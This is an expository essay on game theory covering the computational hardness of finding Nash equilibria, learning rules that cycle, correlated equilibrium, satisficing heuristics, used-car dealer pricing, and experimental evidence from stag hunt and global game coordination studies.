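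In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that pays each player at least a given amount. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Finding any one equilibrium can't be NP-complete in the usual sense because, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out, the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. The answer can be no when the equilibrium must also pay each player a minimum amount.

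Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed how to turn any logic puzzle into a game that always has one poor equilibrium. The game has a better equilibrium only if the puzzle has a solution, in which case the players randomise over the parts of that solution. Anyone who could find even an approximately best equilibrium could therefore solve the puzzle. For the same reason, knowing one equilibrium doesn't make it easy to find a second. *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026) also lists finding a second equilibrium as NP-complete.

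The problem remains hard even when small errors are allowed. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) studies the problem of finding an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the highest that any ε-equilibrium offers. For ε below 1/8, it proves a quasi-polynomial lower bound on the running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such bounds hold almost unchanged under an older and weaker hypothesis, and its method appears to cover this bound too.

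Other ways of choosing among equilibria are no easier to compute. The tracing procedure is a homotopy method, which starts from an easy problem and gradually changes it into the one of interest. Goldberg's survey describes proofs that finding the particular equilibrium such a method reaches can be PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Every equilibrium of a typical game has an index of +1 or −1. In the stag hunt, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the fragile mixed one has −1. Even requiring an index of +1 can make the search harder. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) concerns this problem, which is equivalent to finding the end of a path in a directed graph. If any equilibrium will do, finding either an end or another start is enough.

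### Random payoffs and private types

When the payoff distribution is known, players who care only about averages have little extra to compute, since they can replace each uncertain payoff with its mean. A player who wants a payoff he can rely on has a harder calculation, because he must also work out how the risks of his actions partly cancel when he mixes them.

Private types greatly increase the number of strategies. If each hunter's estimate of the stag can take 30 values, a pure strategy gives an action for every value, so he has more than a billion pure strategies instead of two. We can avoid listing them by treating each type as a separate player, which gives 60 players with two actions each. Finding a mixed equilibrium then stays within PPAD. However, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a game with types has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, whereas without types we can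 decide this by checking every cell of the payoff table.

Private information can also make a game easier to solve. In the investment game with noisy estimates, each investor needs only a single threshold, which Morris and Shin's shortcut finds in one line of calculation.

### Learning rules that go round in circles

Economists often defend equilibrium by arguing that the players "will eventually get there", however hard it is to calculate. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this defence moves the debate from calculation to learning, where equilibrium has other problems.

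Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and Ann wins if the coins match. If they take turns making best replies, they never reach the equilibrium, in which each shows heads with probability one half. If both start with heads, Bob switches to tails, Ann follows, Bob switches back to heads, Ann follows again, and the cycle restarts.

Smaller steps don't solve this problem. Suppose that in every round, each player works out how much better heads would do than tails against the other's current probabilities, then changes their own probability of heads by 2.5 per cent of the difference. Ann starts at 0.6 and Bob at 0.5. After 16 rounds, Ann is close to 0.5, but Bob has dropped to 0.39. After 63 rounds, they have circled the equilibrium once and are further from it than when they started, with Ann at 0.64 and Bob back at 0.5. After about 330 rounds, Bob is showing tails every time.

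In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth "uncoupled" learning rule reliably reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. They called a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on what everyone is doing and on his own payoffs, but not on other people's payoffs.

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) makes the argument for a family of three-player games, but matching pennies shows how it works. Ann's equilibrium strategy has to leave Bob indifferent, so it depends on his payoffs and not on hers. If Bob won 3 instead of 1 for showing tails against her heads, she would have to show heads a third of the time instead of half, although her own payoffs were the same. Ann's learning rule can't take Bob's payoffs into account. When Bob shows heads half the time, she is indifferent,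 and her rule has to leave her probability unchanged, because for all she knows it may be the equilibrium one. So if something shifts her slightly away from the equilibrium probability, her own rule doesn't move her back. The same is true of Bob. But a smooth process settles reliably only if the players' own tendencies to return have a positive sum, and here each of them is zero.

The theorem does not rule out rules that reach only an approximate equilibrium, or rules that also react to trends. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) notes that several uncoupled rules reach an approximate equilibrium, but proves that with many players, any such rule needs exponentially many rounds in some games. Rules that also react to trends can reach equilibrium in some games where simpler rules keep cycling, but *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*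 (2023) shows that every such rule fails in some other game.

Players who know the whole game could pick one of its equilibria and move straight towards it. Biggar and colleagues point out that this always works, but that players must find the equilibrium before they can take the first step. They conjecture that no rule whose steps are all quick to compute converges in every game, unless PPAD problems have fast solutions after all. The conjecture is strong because it covers rules that take any number of steps. They also show that the usual type of proof is unlikely to settle it.

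### How often learning settles

Impossibility theorems need only one bad game, so they don't tell us how common bad games are. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, addressed this by drawing two-player payoff tables at random. They looked for cycles of best replies like the one in matching pennies. With 30 actions per player and no correlation between the players' payoffs, the results were:

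| Type of game | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Pure equilibria but no cycles | 16% |
| Both pure equilibria and cycles | 48% |
| Cycles but no pure equilibrium | 36% |

Competition makes cycles more common. When the players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.7, what was good for one player was usually bad for the other. Even with 10 actions each, only 2.7 per cent of these games had no cycle.

Pangallo and colleagues then simulated six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 actions, starting each game from 100 different points. The share of actions that were part of cycles explained more than three-quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle. The six included a reinforcement rule with an aspiration level, which followed the same pattern. The aspiration rules that reliably reach the best outcome do so in particular kinds of game, and learning from satisfaction alone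 doesn't prevent cycling.

Pangallo and colleagues stress that real games aren't random. Coordination games have no best-reply cycles, so two hunters who take turns making best replies will always settle on stag or hare, but they may settle on the wrong one.

### Correlated equilibrium

Optimisers can also aim for Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. The players receive signals drawn from a known distribution, and each does best by following his own signal if the others follow theirs. For example, the hunters could agree to hunt stag on clear mornings and hare on cloudy ones, and neither would want to deviate on either kind of day. If half of all mornings are clear, they average 3.5 each and neither ever hunts stag alone, whereas in the mixed equilibrium one of them does so three times in eight.

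The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find one quickly. For two players with 100 actions each, there are 10,000 probabilities and 19,800 conditions, which is routine for a computer. The same programme can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, whereas finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

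Under a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, a player calculates how much more he would have earned so far if he had used some other action every time he used his current one. He then switches to that action with a probability proportional to this regret. If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria in every game. The rule is uncoupled, but it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because play may keep moving around within that set.

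Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and so is any lottery over Nash equilibria, so correlated equilibrium allows more outcomes and makes the selection problem worse. Regret doesn't lead two hunters who always take hare to switch to stag either, because each would have got 0 instead of 3 by hunting stag alone.

### Ordinary games and whole populations

Optimisers also reply that PPAD-completeness is about the worst case. The hard games in the proofs simulate computer circuits, and nobody has shown that ordinary markets do. Some random games are known to be easy to solve. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites a 2025 method that takes polynomial time on average when every payoff is randomly 0 or 1. But *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that Chen, Deng and Teng proved that hard games don't in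 general become easy when their payoffs change slightly at random. Hard games are therefore not just isolated cases, though they may still be rare in practice.

Another reply is that an equilibrium can describe a population without anyone computing it. In a large crowd playing matching pennies in random pairs, half the people on each side may always show heads and the other half tails. Nobody randomises or knows the theory, yet nobody could gain by changing. But the crowd still has to reach those shares. If crowds following rules simple enough to program reached equilibrium quickly in every game, we could find equilibria quickly by simulating them. This reply therefore works best for games where simple learning is known to converge.

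### Whether lower standards make the problem easier

Deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be as hard when players satisfice as when they optimise. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies k-satisficing equilibria, in which each player makes one of his k best replies. It considers games with many players and represents each game by a short program that calculates payoffs, because a table for 100 players with three actions each would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ cells. In such games, it is NP-complete to decide whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists. The paper proves that it is also NP-complete to decide whether there is an outcome in which nobody makes his worst reply, and that the same is true of every standard in between.

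A fixed aspiration level doesn't make the problem easier in general. Suppose 100 people each set one switch in a logic puzzle, and all of them get 1 if the puzzle is solved and 0 if it isn't. If everyone aspires to a payoff of 1, they have to solve the puzzle to be satisfied.

The problem becomes easier if some players may fail. Suppose at least a share α of the players must each choose from the best share β of their actions. Ahunbay and colleagues proved that finding such an outcome is easy when α is no larger than β and NP-hard when it is larger. The first case is easy because, if all players choose at random, each has at least a β chance of meeting the standard, so on average at least a share β of them do. With ten actions each, it is easy to find an outcome in which 90 per cent of the players avoid their worst reply, but hard to find one in which 20 per cent make their best reply.

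A high rank doesn't guarantee a good payoff, though. If only a few of a player's thousands of actions give any payoff, he could choose from his top tenth and still get nothing. When Deng and colleagues measured errors by payoff, the problem stayed hard with enough players, even if 90 per cent of them were allowed to miss the standard.

The satisficer is therefore right that we can't assume players find exact equilibria in every kind of large game, but wrong to suppose that near-equilibria are generally easier to reach. His strongest remaining argument is that an individual aspiration learner only has to compare two numbers after each round, however large the game is. This requires little computation from him, but it doesn't guarantee that he and the other players will end up satisfied.

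How much these theorems matter in practice depends on which games people play. Researchers could estimate payoff tables for real auctions, roads and markets, count the best-reply cycles, and check whether behaviour settles down in games with few cycles. Experimenters could also add actions to a game while keeping its equilibria the same. If players' losses from missing their best replies grew with the number of actions even after long practice, the difficulty of computing would be a real limit on behaviour. If the losses stayed small, the hard cases would matter much less to the choice between optimising and satisficing.

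## How simple rules perform when payoffs are partly unknown

A player who can't compute an equilibrium, or doesn't know all the payoffs, can still follow a simple rule such as satisficing. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising under risk, when the probabilities are known, but Artinger and colleagues argue that it can do better under uncertainty or in problems too large to compute.

### Why ignoring information can help

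Their explanation comes from statistics. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is a rule's systematic error. Variance is the error from estimating the rule's parameters from a limited sample, since a different sample might have given different estimates. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose a hunter moves to a new forest and wants to know what a shared stag is worth there on average. Forest averages vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and single days vary around the forest's average with a standard deviation of 2. If he always guesses 4, his average squared error is 0.25. If he uses the average of his first four days, his estimate is unbiased, but its variance, and so its average squared error, is 4/4, or 1. Guessing 4 is more accurate on average until he has hunted for 16 days.

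A hunter who knew both standard deviations could beat both methods by giving a weight of one fifth to his four-day average and four fifths to the figure 4, which reduces the squared error to 0.2. So the optimiser still does best under risk. The crude rule outperforms only someone who has to estimate the numbers he needs from a few days of data and trusts those estimates completely.

Most of the evidence that Artinger and colleagues review concerns prediction. One rule predicts that customers will buy again if they have bought something within a set number of days. Across 60 data sets, it was more accurate than logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning method. But in another comparison, on 63 data sets, the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the samples grew. Some successful simple rules are also not forms of satisficing. For example, dividing an investment equally among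 all available assets involves neither an aspiration level nor a search.

Customers don't try to outwit the firm that predicts their purchases, but players in a game may try to outwit each other. For this reason, the philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that simple rules would work between intelligent opponents: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another."

### Ten rules in a million kinds of trouble

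In 2020 Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, tested this doubt by simulation. They had ten decision rules play each other in two-player games that the players meet only once. In one of their examples, the row player chooses Up, Middle or Down and the column player chooses Left, Centre or Right:

| | Row player gets: Left | Centre | Right | Column player gets: Left | Centre | Right |
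|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 58 | 32 | 94 | 57 | 89 | 41 |
| **Middle** | 34 | 23 | 37 | 46 | 31 | 16 |
| **Down** | 70 | 41 | 23 | 74 | 12 | 53 |

A Level-1 row player ignores the column player's payoffs and treats the columns as equally likely. He chooses Up, which averages 61, compared with 45 for Down and 31 for Middle. A Dominance-1 row player first rules out Right, because Left gives the column player a higher payoff in every row. Down averages 55.5 over the two remaining columns and Up averages 45, so he chooses Down, which is also his choice in the game's only pure equilibrium, Down and Left.

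The stag hunt divides the ten rules more sharply:

| Rule | What it chooses | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | Best average payoff if the other's actions are equally likely | Hare |
| Dominance-1 | The same, after removing actions that are always worse for the other | Hare |
| Level-2 | Best reply to a Level-1 player | Hare |
| Level-3 | Best reply to a Level-2 player | Hare |
| Maximin | Best worst-case payoff | Hare |
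| Maximax | Action with the highest possible payoff | Stag |
| Social maximum | Action that could give the highest total for both players | Stag |
| Equality | Action that could give the smallest gap between the players | Either |
| Nash | Its part in the pure equilibrium with the highest total | Stag |
| Random | Any action, with equal chances | Either |

Level-1 is Skyrms's cautious hunter, who treats the chances as even. In any symmetric two-by-two coordination game, this rule picks the risk-dominant equilibrium.

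The games had between 2 and 20 actions per player. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig drew the payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The correlation between the two players' payoffs was 0.5 (shared interests), 0 (unrelated interests) or −0.5 (opposed interests). They hid between 0 and 80 per cent of the payoffs from each player, who filled the gaps with random draws from a distribution fitted to the payoffs he could see. They generated 25,000 games for each of the 969 combinations of number of actions, correlation and percentage of hidden payoffs.

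The rules were judged in three ways. The first is a rule's average payoff when all opposing rules are about equally common. The second is its average payoff against whichever opposing rule is worst for it. The third is its average rank, on a scale from 0 to 100, across every possible mixture of opponents.

### Results by setting

The table gives the first two measures for the most important rules, averaged over all sizes of game and all shares of missing payoffs:

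| Rule | All opponents: opposed | Unrelated | Shared | Worst opponent: opposed | Unrelated | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 40.6 | −23.5 | 22.2 | 25.0 |
| Dominance-1 | 16.4 | 26.1 | 40.8 | −21.6 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Level-2 | 12.4 | 23.3 | 38.5 | −39.1 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Maximin | 12.5 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 16.2 |
| Social maximum | 3.4 | 20.4 | 44.8 | −9.8 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
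| Nash | 1.9 | 18.7 | 43.1 | −8.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

Level-1 and Dominance-1 did best on average when interests were unrelated or opposed. They also did best on the third measure, with scores of 79 and 86 in both settings, compared with 54 and 33 for Nash. More elaborate reasoning about the opponent didn't help on average, because most opponents didn't reason the way Level-2 and Level-3 players expected.

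Level-1 is weak because it is predictable. When interests are opposed, a Level-2 player averages 66 against a Level-1 player, who averages −23.5. Maximin is the only rule in the table that avoids an average loss against its worst opponent in these games.

Missing payoffs harmed Nash the most. When players had opposed interests and only 20 per cent of payoffs were missing, Nash picked the same action as it would have with full information less than 20 per cent of the time. A wrong guess about one payoff can create or remove an equilibrium, but it shifts an average only slightly. Level-1's relative performance improved further when players knew all their own payoffs and only some of their opponents' were missing, because Level-1 uses only a player's own payoffs.

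### Shared interests and the choice of a rule

With shared interests, Social maximum and Nash came out ahead on average, and Social maximum did better than Nash when more than about 40 per cent of payoffs were missing. The lead over Level-1 looks modest, at 44.8 to 40.6, but that average includes opponents who choose at random or care only about equality. Results for particular pairs show much more clearly what coordination is worth. These are a player's average payoffs when both players use one of two rules:

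| Interests | Both Social maximum | Social maximum against Level-1 | Level-1 against Social maximum | Both Level-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 114.3 | 38.9 | 49.1 | 41.0 |
| Unrelated | 73.9 | 13.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Opposed | 39.0 | −9.7 | 32.4 | 10.4 |

In every row, each rule is the better reply to itself, and both players do best if both use Social maximum. Choosing between the two rules is therefore also a stag hunt. With shared interests the choice is easy, because a player loses only 2.1 by using Social maximum against a Level-1 player and gains 65.2 by using it against another Social maximum player. Social maximum is then worth using if the chance of meeting another player who uses it is above about 3 per cent. The threshold rises to 23 per cent with unrelated interests and 75 per cent with opposed interests, the same as in the original stag hunt.

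These thresholds assume that the other player uses one of the two rules, and they average over very different games. They are still evidence against treating Level-1 as a safe general choice. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig expect that Social maximum or Nash could spread to a whole population once enough players used it.

### A handicapped equilibrium player

The Nash rule was at a serious disadvantage because it could use only pure equilibria and chose at random when it found none. With full information and opposed interests, 21 per cent of two-action games have no pure equilibrium, rising to 55 per cent with four actions and 93 per cent with twenty. With shared interests, the figure never exceeds about 7 per cent.

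Spiliopoulos and Hertwig left out mixed equilibria partly because people are unlikely to compute them in a game they play once. A computer took more than eight hours to list all the equilibria of one game with 20 actions per player. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also checked the results for games in which the Nash player saw at least one pure equilibrium. There, Nash was in the top group on the average measure in all three settings, but always alongside a simpler rule (Level-1 and Dominance-1 when interests were unrelated or opposed, and Social maximum when they were shared). It still did much worse than Level-1 and Dominance-1 against the worst opponent. This suggests that Nash's poor average with opposed interests came largely from having to choose at random when it saw no pure equilibrium, which doesn't explain its poor results against the worst opponent.

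The Nash player also had an advantage in games with several pure equilibria. It always picked the one with the highest total payoff, so it never faced the problem of selecting among them. Two Nash players with full information would always hunt the stag together in a stag hunt, but the simulation doesn't show how they would have learned to do so.

### How much an aspiration level would cost

None of the ten rules satisfices in Simon's sense, because none has an aspiration level or stops searching when it finds something good enough. Level-1 optimises, since it picks the action with the highest expected payoff on the assumption that the other player is equally likely to choose any action. Its success is evidence that simple beliefs about opponents can work well, but it isn't evidence for satisficing.

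Spiliopoulos and Hertwig connect their worst-opponent measure with satisficing, because the payoff a rule guarantees could serve as a minimum aspiration level. But picking the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff is still a form of maximising.

We can calculate how much payoff a player would give up by using an aspiration level in one of their simplest settings. Suppose each player has 20 actions, all payoffs are visible, interests are unrelated and the opponent chooses at random. The average payoffs of a player's actions then have a standard deviation of 100/√20, or about 22. Level-1 picks the best of the 20, which averages about 42. A satisficer who examines his actions one at a time and takes the first that averages at least 22, or the best if none does, gets about 34 and examines only about six actions. If his aspiration level is 0, he examines about two and gets 18.

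The satisficer with the higher standard therefore gets four fifths of the optimiser's payoff with less than a third of the work. But he needs some idea of what a good payoff is in games like these, because with a standard of 0 he gets less than half of the optimiser's payoff.

### Used-car dealers

Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, found that 97 per cent of 628 German used-car dealers set prices by an aspiration rule. Like Simon's house seller, the dealers start with a high price and wait. If nobody buys the car, they lower the price and wait again.

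A longer working paper by Artinger and Gigerenzer, *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, describes the data. For 15 months from December 2010, they followed advertisements for two BMW models on Autoscout, a website that listed about 78 per cent of the used cars sold in Germany. They treated cars as identical if they matched on 27 attributes, including mileage to the nearest 10,000 kilometres, and tracked 16,356 cars from the first advertisement to the last. On average, dealers set their first price a little less than halfway up the range from the cheapest matching car to the most expensive. Those who changed their prices waited 33 days on average and then cut them by about 3 per cent.

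| Pattern | Share of dealers | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Hold each price for a similar time (24 days on average) | 51% | 64% |
| Shorten the wait after each cut (47, 40, then 37 days) | 27% | 31% |
| Never change the price | 19% | 3% |
| No clear pattern | 3% | 2% |

The 97 per cent includes the dealers who never changed a price. A fixed price can be an aspiration level, but it could equally result from careful calculation. Excluding these dealers lowers the figure to 78 per cent, although they sold few of the cars.

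Falling prices alone are also weak evidence, since the house seller who worked backwards from his last day lowered his minimum price too. The fixed waiting times are stronger evidence. Of 55 dealers interviewed, 88 per cent said they considered a new price after a set interval, and only 6 per cent said they changed prices when they noticed a shift in the market or in their costs. On the same day, 14 per cent of the cars were priced differently from a matching car at the same dealership. The rule explains this too, because one of the two had been there longer.

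Dealers waited about 3 per cent less for each additional competitor in their region. Artinger and Gigerenzer interpret this as dealers adapting the rule to local conditions. But competition, population density and regional income together explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in waiting times.

### An equilibrium without optimisers

The market as a whole nevertheless resembled an equilibrium that the economist Hal Varian described in 1980. In his model, some customers always buy the cheapest car and others choose a seller without comparing prices. A low price attracts the first group and a high price earns more from the second, so in equilibrium sellers randomise between the two extremes. The model predicts that both the average price and the spread of prices rise when more matching cars are on offer. Artinger and Gigerenzer found both effects, while two rival models each predicted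 at least one of them incorrectly.

The dealers didn't randomise, since 97 per cent of their price changes were cuts. The market can therefore look like an equilibrium in some respects even if nobody follows the equilibrium strategy. But matching the direction of two trends is a fairly easy test, and other models might pass it.

Artinger and Gigerenzer also estimated that the dealers made 18 per cent profit per car, compared with 7 per cent if they had used Varian's randomised prices. They call this "first evidence" that the rule can be more profitable. The estimate depends heavily on their assumptions, because they observed neither sale prices nor costs. They took the last advertised price as the sale price, set the basic cost of a car at 77.7 per cent of the average final price of matching cars, and added 0.1 per cent for each day on the lot. A car that sold for the average final price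 after the average wait of 37 days would therefore have made 100 − 77.7 − 3.7, or 18.6 per cent, whatever rule its dealer had used.

The 7 per cent is the margin at the highest price any customer would pay, multiplied by the seller's share of the customers who don't compare prices. This calculation allows for customers who buy elsewhere, whereas the dealers' figure counts every car that left the website as sold. For the highest acceptable price, Artinger and Gigerenzer used the highest final price of any matching car in the 15 months, which favours Varian's strategy. But the two figures measure different things, so we can't use the gap between them to work out what one dealer would gain or lose by switching.

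### Comparing like with like

A dealer network could test its usual pricing rule against a program that estimates demand from past sales and recalculates the best price every day. Artinger and Gigerenzer also want to see their rule tested against dynamic pricing models of this kind. The network would randomly assign half its cars to each method and compare the results using actual sale prices and costs. According to the argument about bias and variance, the simple rule should do best for rare cars, where the program has little data, and lose its advantage for common ones.

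A better simulation would include players with real aspiration levels. Artinger and colleagues cite a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt in which firms that maximised expected profit competed over many periods with satisficers and simple learners. The starting conditions strongly affected which type survived, and the maximisers did not always win.

A test using Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's games would also need a stronger optimiser, one that averages over the missing payoffs, learns how common each type of opponent is and plays the best response to that mixture. If its estimates were exactly right, no other rule could earn more on average against the same opponents, so the test should measure how many games it must observe before it earns more than a satisficer. Each type should also play against copies of itself, because a rule that does well against a mix of opponents may still lead two players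 who both use it to the worse equilibrium, such as both hunting hare in a stag hunt.

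## What people do in coordination experiments

Experimenters have run versions of the stag hunt since the early 1990s, usually with students playing for small sums of money. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pools data from eight of these experiments, in which 970 subjects played with changing partners and couldn't talk to them first. Three of the eight included a game equivalent to the original stag hunt, with its payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. Of the 110 subjects who played it, 60 per cent hunted stag in the first round and 56 per cent in the eighth. Payoff dominance predicts that everyone will hunt stag, and risk dominance predicts that nobody will. The share of stag hunters in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across sessions, so each prediction held in at least one session.

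### When players know the payoffs

Dal Bó and colleagues found a better predictor, the highest chance of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still worth hunting. This figure is 25 per cent in the original game. In the pooled data, a rise of 10 percentage points in the figure went with a rise of about 18 points in the share of subjects hunting stag in the eighth round. Stag becomes risk-dominant when the figure passes 50 per cent, but passing that threshold made no clear extra difference by that round. The same pattern appeared in a new experiment in which subjects played sixteen stag hunts at once, although they hunted stag less often in the intermediate games.

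The best replies are not all that matters, however. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck published an experiment in 2001 with three stag hunts, each played by 64 subjects in groups of eight for 75 rounds. In all three games, stag is worth hunting only if the partner does so with a probability of at least 0.8. The games differ in how much a wrong choice costs. On a scale where a shared stag is worth 45 and a lone stag hunter gets 0, they look like this:

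| Hare, if the other hunts stag | Hare, if both hunt it | Cost of hunting stag at even odds | Hunted stag in round 1 | Hunted stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 15 | 53% | 31% |
| 40 | 20 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 42 | 12 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% |

The third column is the difference between the average payoffs of hare and stag when the partner is equally likely to hunt either. The percentages are from Dal Bó and colleagues, whose figures for the last game include 64 subjects from another experiment with the same game.

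In *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007), groups always ended up at the risk-dominant equilibrium when mistakes cost a lot, but sometimes reached the payoff-dominant one when they cost little. The cost of a mistake doesn't explain all the variation, though. In other experiments with the same threshold of 0.8 and a cost of 13.5 on this scale, only 13 per cent hunted stag in the eighth round. Dal Bó and colleagues think part of the variation comes from how often the same two people could expect to meet again.

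Group size has an even larger effect. In 1990 Van Huyck, Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose an effort from 1 to 7. As Crawford describes it, each player's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, and it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, whatever its level. But a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Raising your effort by one step gains 10 cents if everyone else's effort is at least as high as your new one, and otherwise loses 10 cents. So it is worth doing only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that everyone else will match it. If each of 15 others is 90 per cent likely to match it, the chance that they all will is only about 21 per cent.

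The large groups soon settled at the lowest effort. Subjects playing in pairs coordinated on high effort, even though their partners changed. In later experiments with groups of nine, payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the lowest, and groups settled on an equilibrium that depended on the first round's median. Crawford estimates that players were at first very unsure what the others would do, and that this doubt gradually disappeared but its early effects helped determine where they ended up.

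### When players have different estimates

A global game gives each player a private estimate of the payoffs, which in theory can leave only one equilibrium. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory with groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each of 16 rounds, subjects made ten choices between a safe amount of 20 or 50 and a risky option that paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In most sessions, eight people had to choose it when Y was 50, but only three when Y was 70.

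In 13 sessions everyone knew Y. In the other 12, each person had a private estimate that could be off by up to 10. About 92 per cent of the strategies of first-time subjects fitted a sensible threshold rule, under which they took the risk only when Y, or their estimate of it, was high enough. The average thresholds in the most common version of the game were:

| | Safe amount of 20 | Safe amount of 50 |
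|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 20 | 50 |
| Global-game prediction with private estimates | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Global-game prediction as the errors vanish | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| **Observed when everyone knew Y** | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| **Observed with private estimates** | 42.0 | 57.0 |

With private estimates, the theory's predicted threshold was almost exactly right when the safe amount was 20 but 9 points too high when it was 50. When everyone knew Y, thresholds were lower than the global-game prediction, and were close to the payoff-dominance prediction when the safe amount was 50. A published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), concludes that thresholds move in the direction the theory predicts when payoffs change, and that private information makes only a small difference to behaviour.

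Groups with public information coordinated somewhat better. They succeeded with the risky option at values of Y about 2.5 points lower, and over time they made fewer choices that they would have wanted to change afterwards. With private estimates, subjects made about one such choice in ten, but even if they had all used the same threshold, errors in the estimates would have led to 0.6 or 0.7 in ten. Public information also didn't make the outcome harder to predict, although the theory allows several equilibria only when information is public.

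The precision of private estimates also affects people's choices, but not as the theory predicts. *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, by Szkup and Trevino, reports an experiment in which pairs chose between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one with a cost. Suppose the risky option costs 10 and yields t if both choose it. If t is known, both gain from taking the risk whenever t is above 10, but the risk-dominant threshold is 20. The theory predicts that thresholds approach 20 as private estimates become more precise. When Szkup and Trevino reduced the standard deviation of the errors in these estimates from 20 to 10 and then to 1, subjects instead moved towards the efficient threshold, which would be 10 in this example.

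To find out why, they asked subjects what they thought t was and how likely they thought the other player was to take the risk. The estimates of t were fairly accurate, but subjects with precise information were too optimistic about the other player, and those with very noisy information were too pessimistic. A player at the theory's threshold should think the other player has an even chance of taking the risk, however precise the information. People seem to become more confident in their partner when they are surer of the payoff. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let subjects pay for better information. Those who bought the more precise estimates used lower thresholds than the theory predicts and behaved more consistently.

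Private information had a larger effect in one of the games that Cabrales and colleagues tested. Subjects in groups of eight met random partners for 50 rounds. The safe action paid X, which was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and the risky action paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Each player saw a private signal that narrowed X to two or three values. A player whose signal shows that X is at least 80 should play safe. A player with the next lower signal should then play safe too, and after four steps of this reasoning no player should choose the risky action.

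After about 30 rounds, most subjects with private signals had learned to play safe. At the end, they took the risky action only about 12 per cent of the time when they had the signal most favourable to it, which meant that X was 50 or 60. Subjects who knew X took the risk significantly more often in the last five rounds. The comparison is not exact, because a player with that signal should expect X to average 54, while the most favourable value of X for subjects who knew it was 50.

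Cabrales and colleagues also ran a version with nearly the same best replies but smaller losses from a wrong choice. In this version, the difference between public and private information disappeared. Of the eight groups with private signals, four learned to play safe after the most favourable signal, two always took the risk and two took it about 60 per cent of the time. In theory these groups have only one equilibrium, but half of them had not reached it after 50 rounds.

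In a later experiment, groups of eight played 100 rounds of a stag hunt in which the value of a hare kept changing. A shared stag paid 500 and a lone attempt paid 100, so stag was risk-dominant only when a hare was worth less than 300. Most players kept hunting stag even when a hare was worth much more. Their thresholds for switching to hare ranged from 344 to 504 when everyone knew the value, and from 289 to 511 when they had private estimates. In both cases play approached payoff dominance. Groups that ended with low thresholds tended to have started with low ones.

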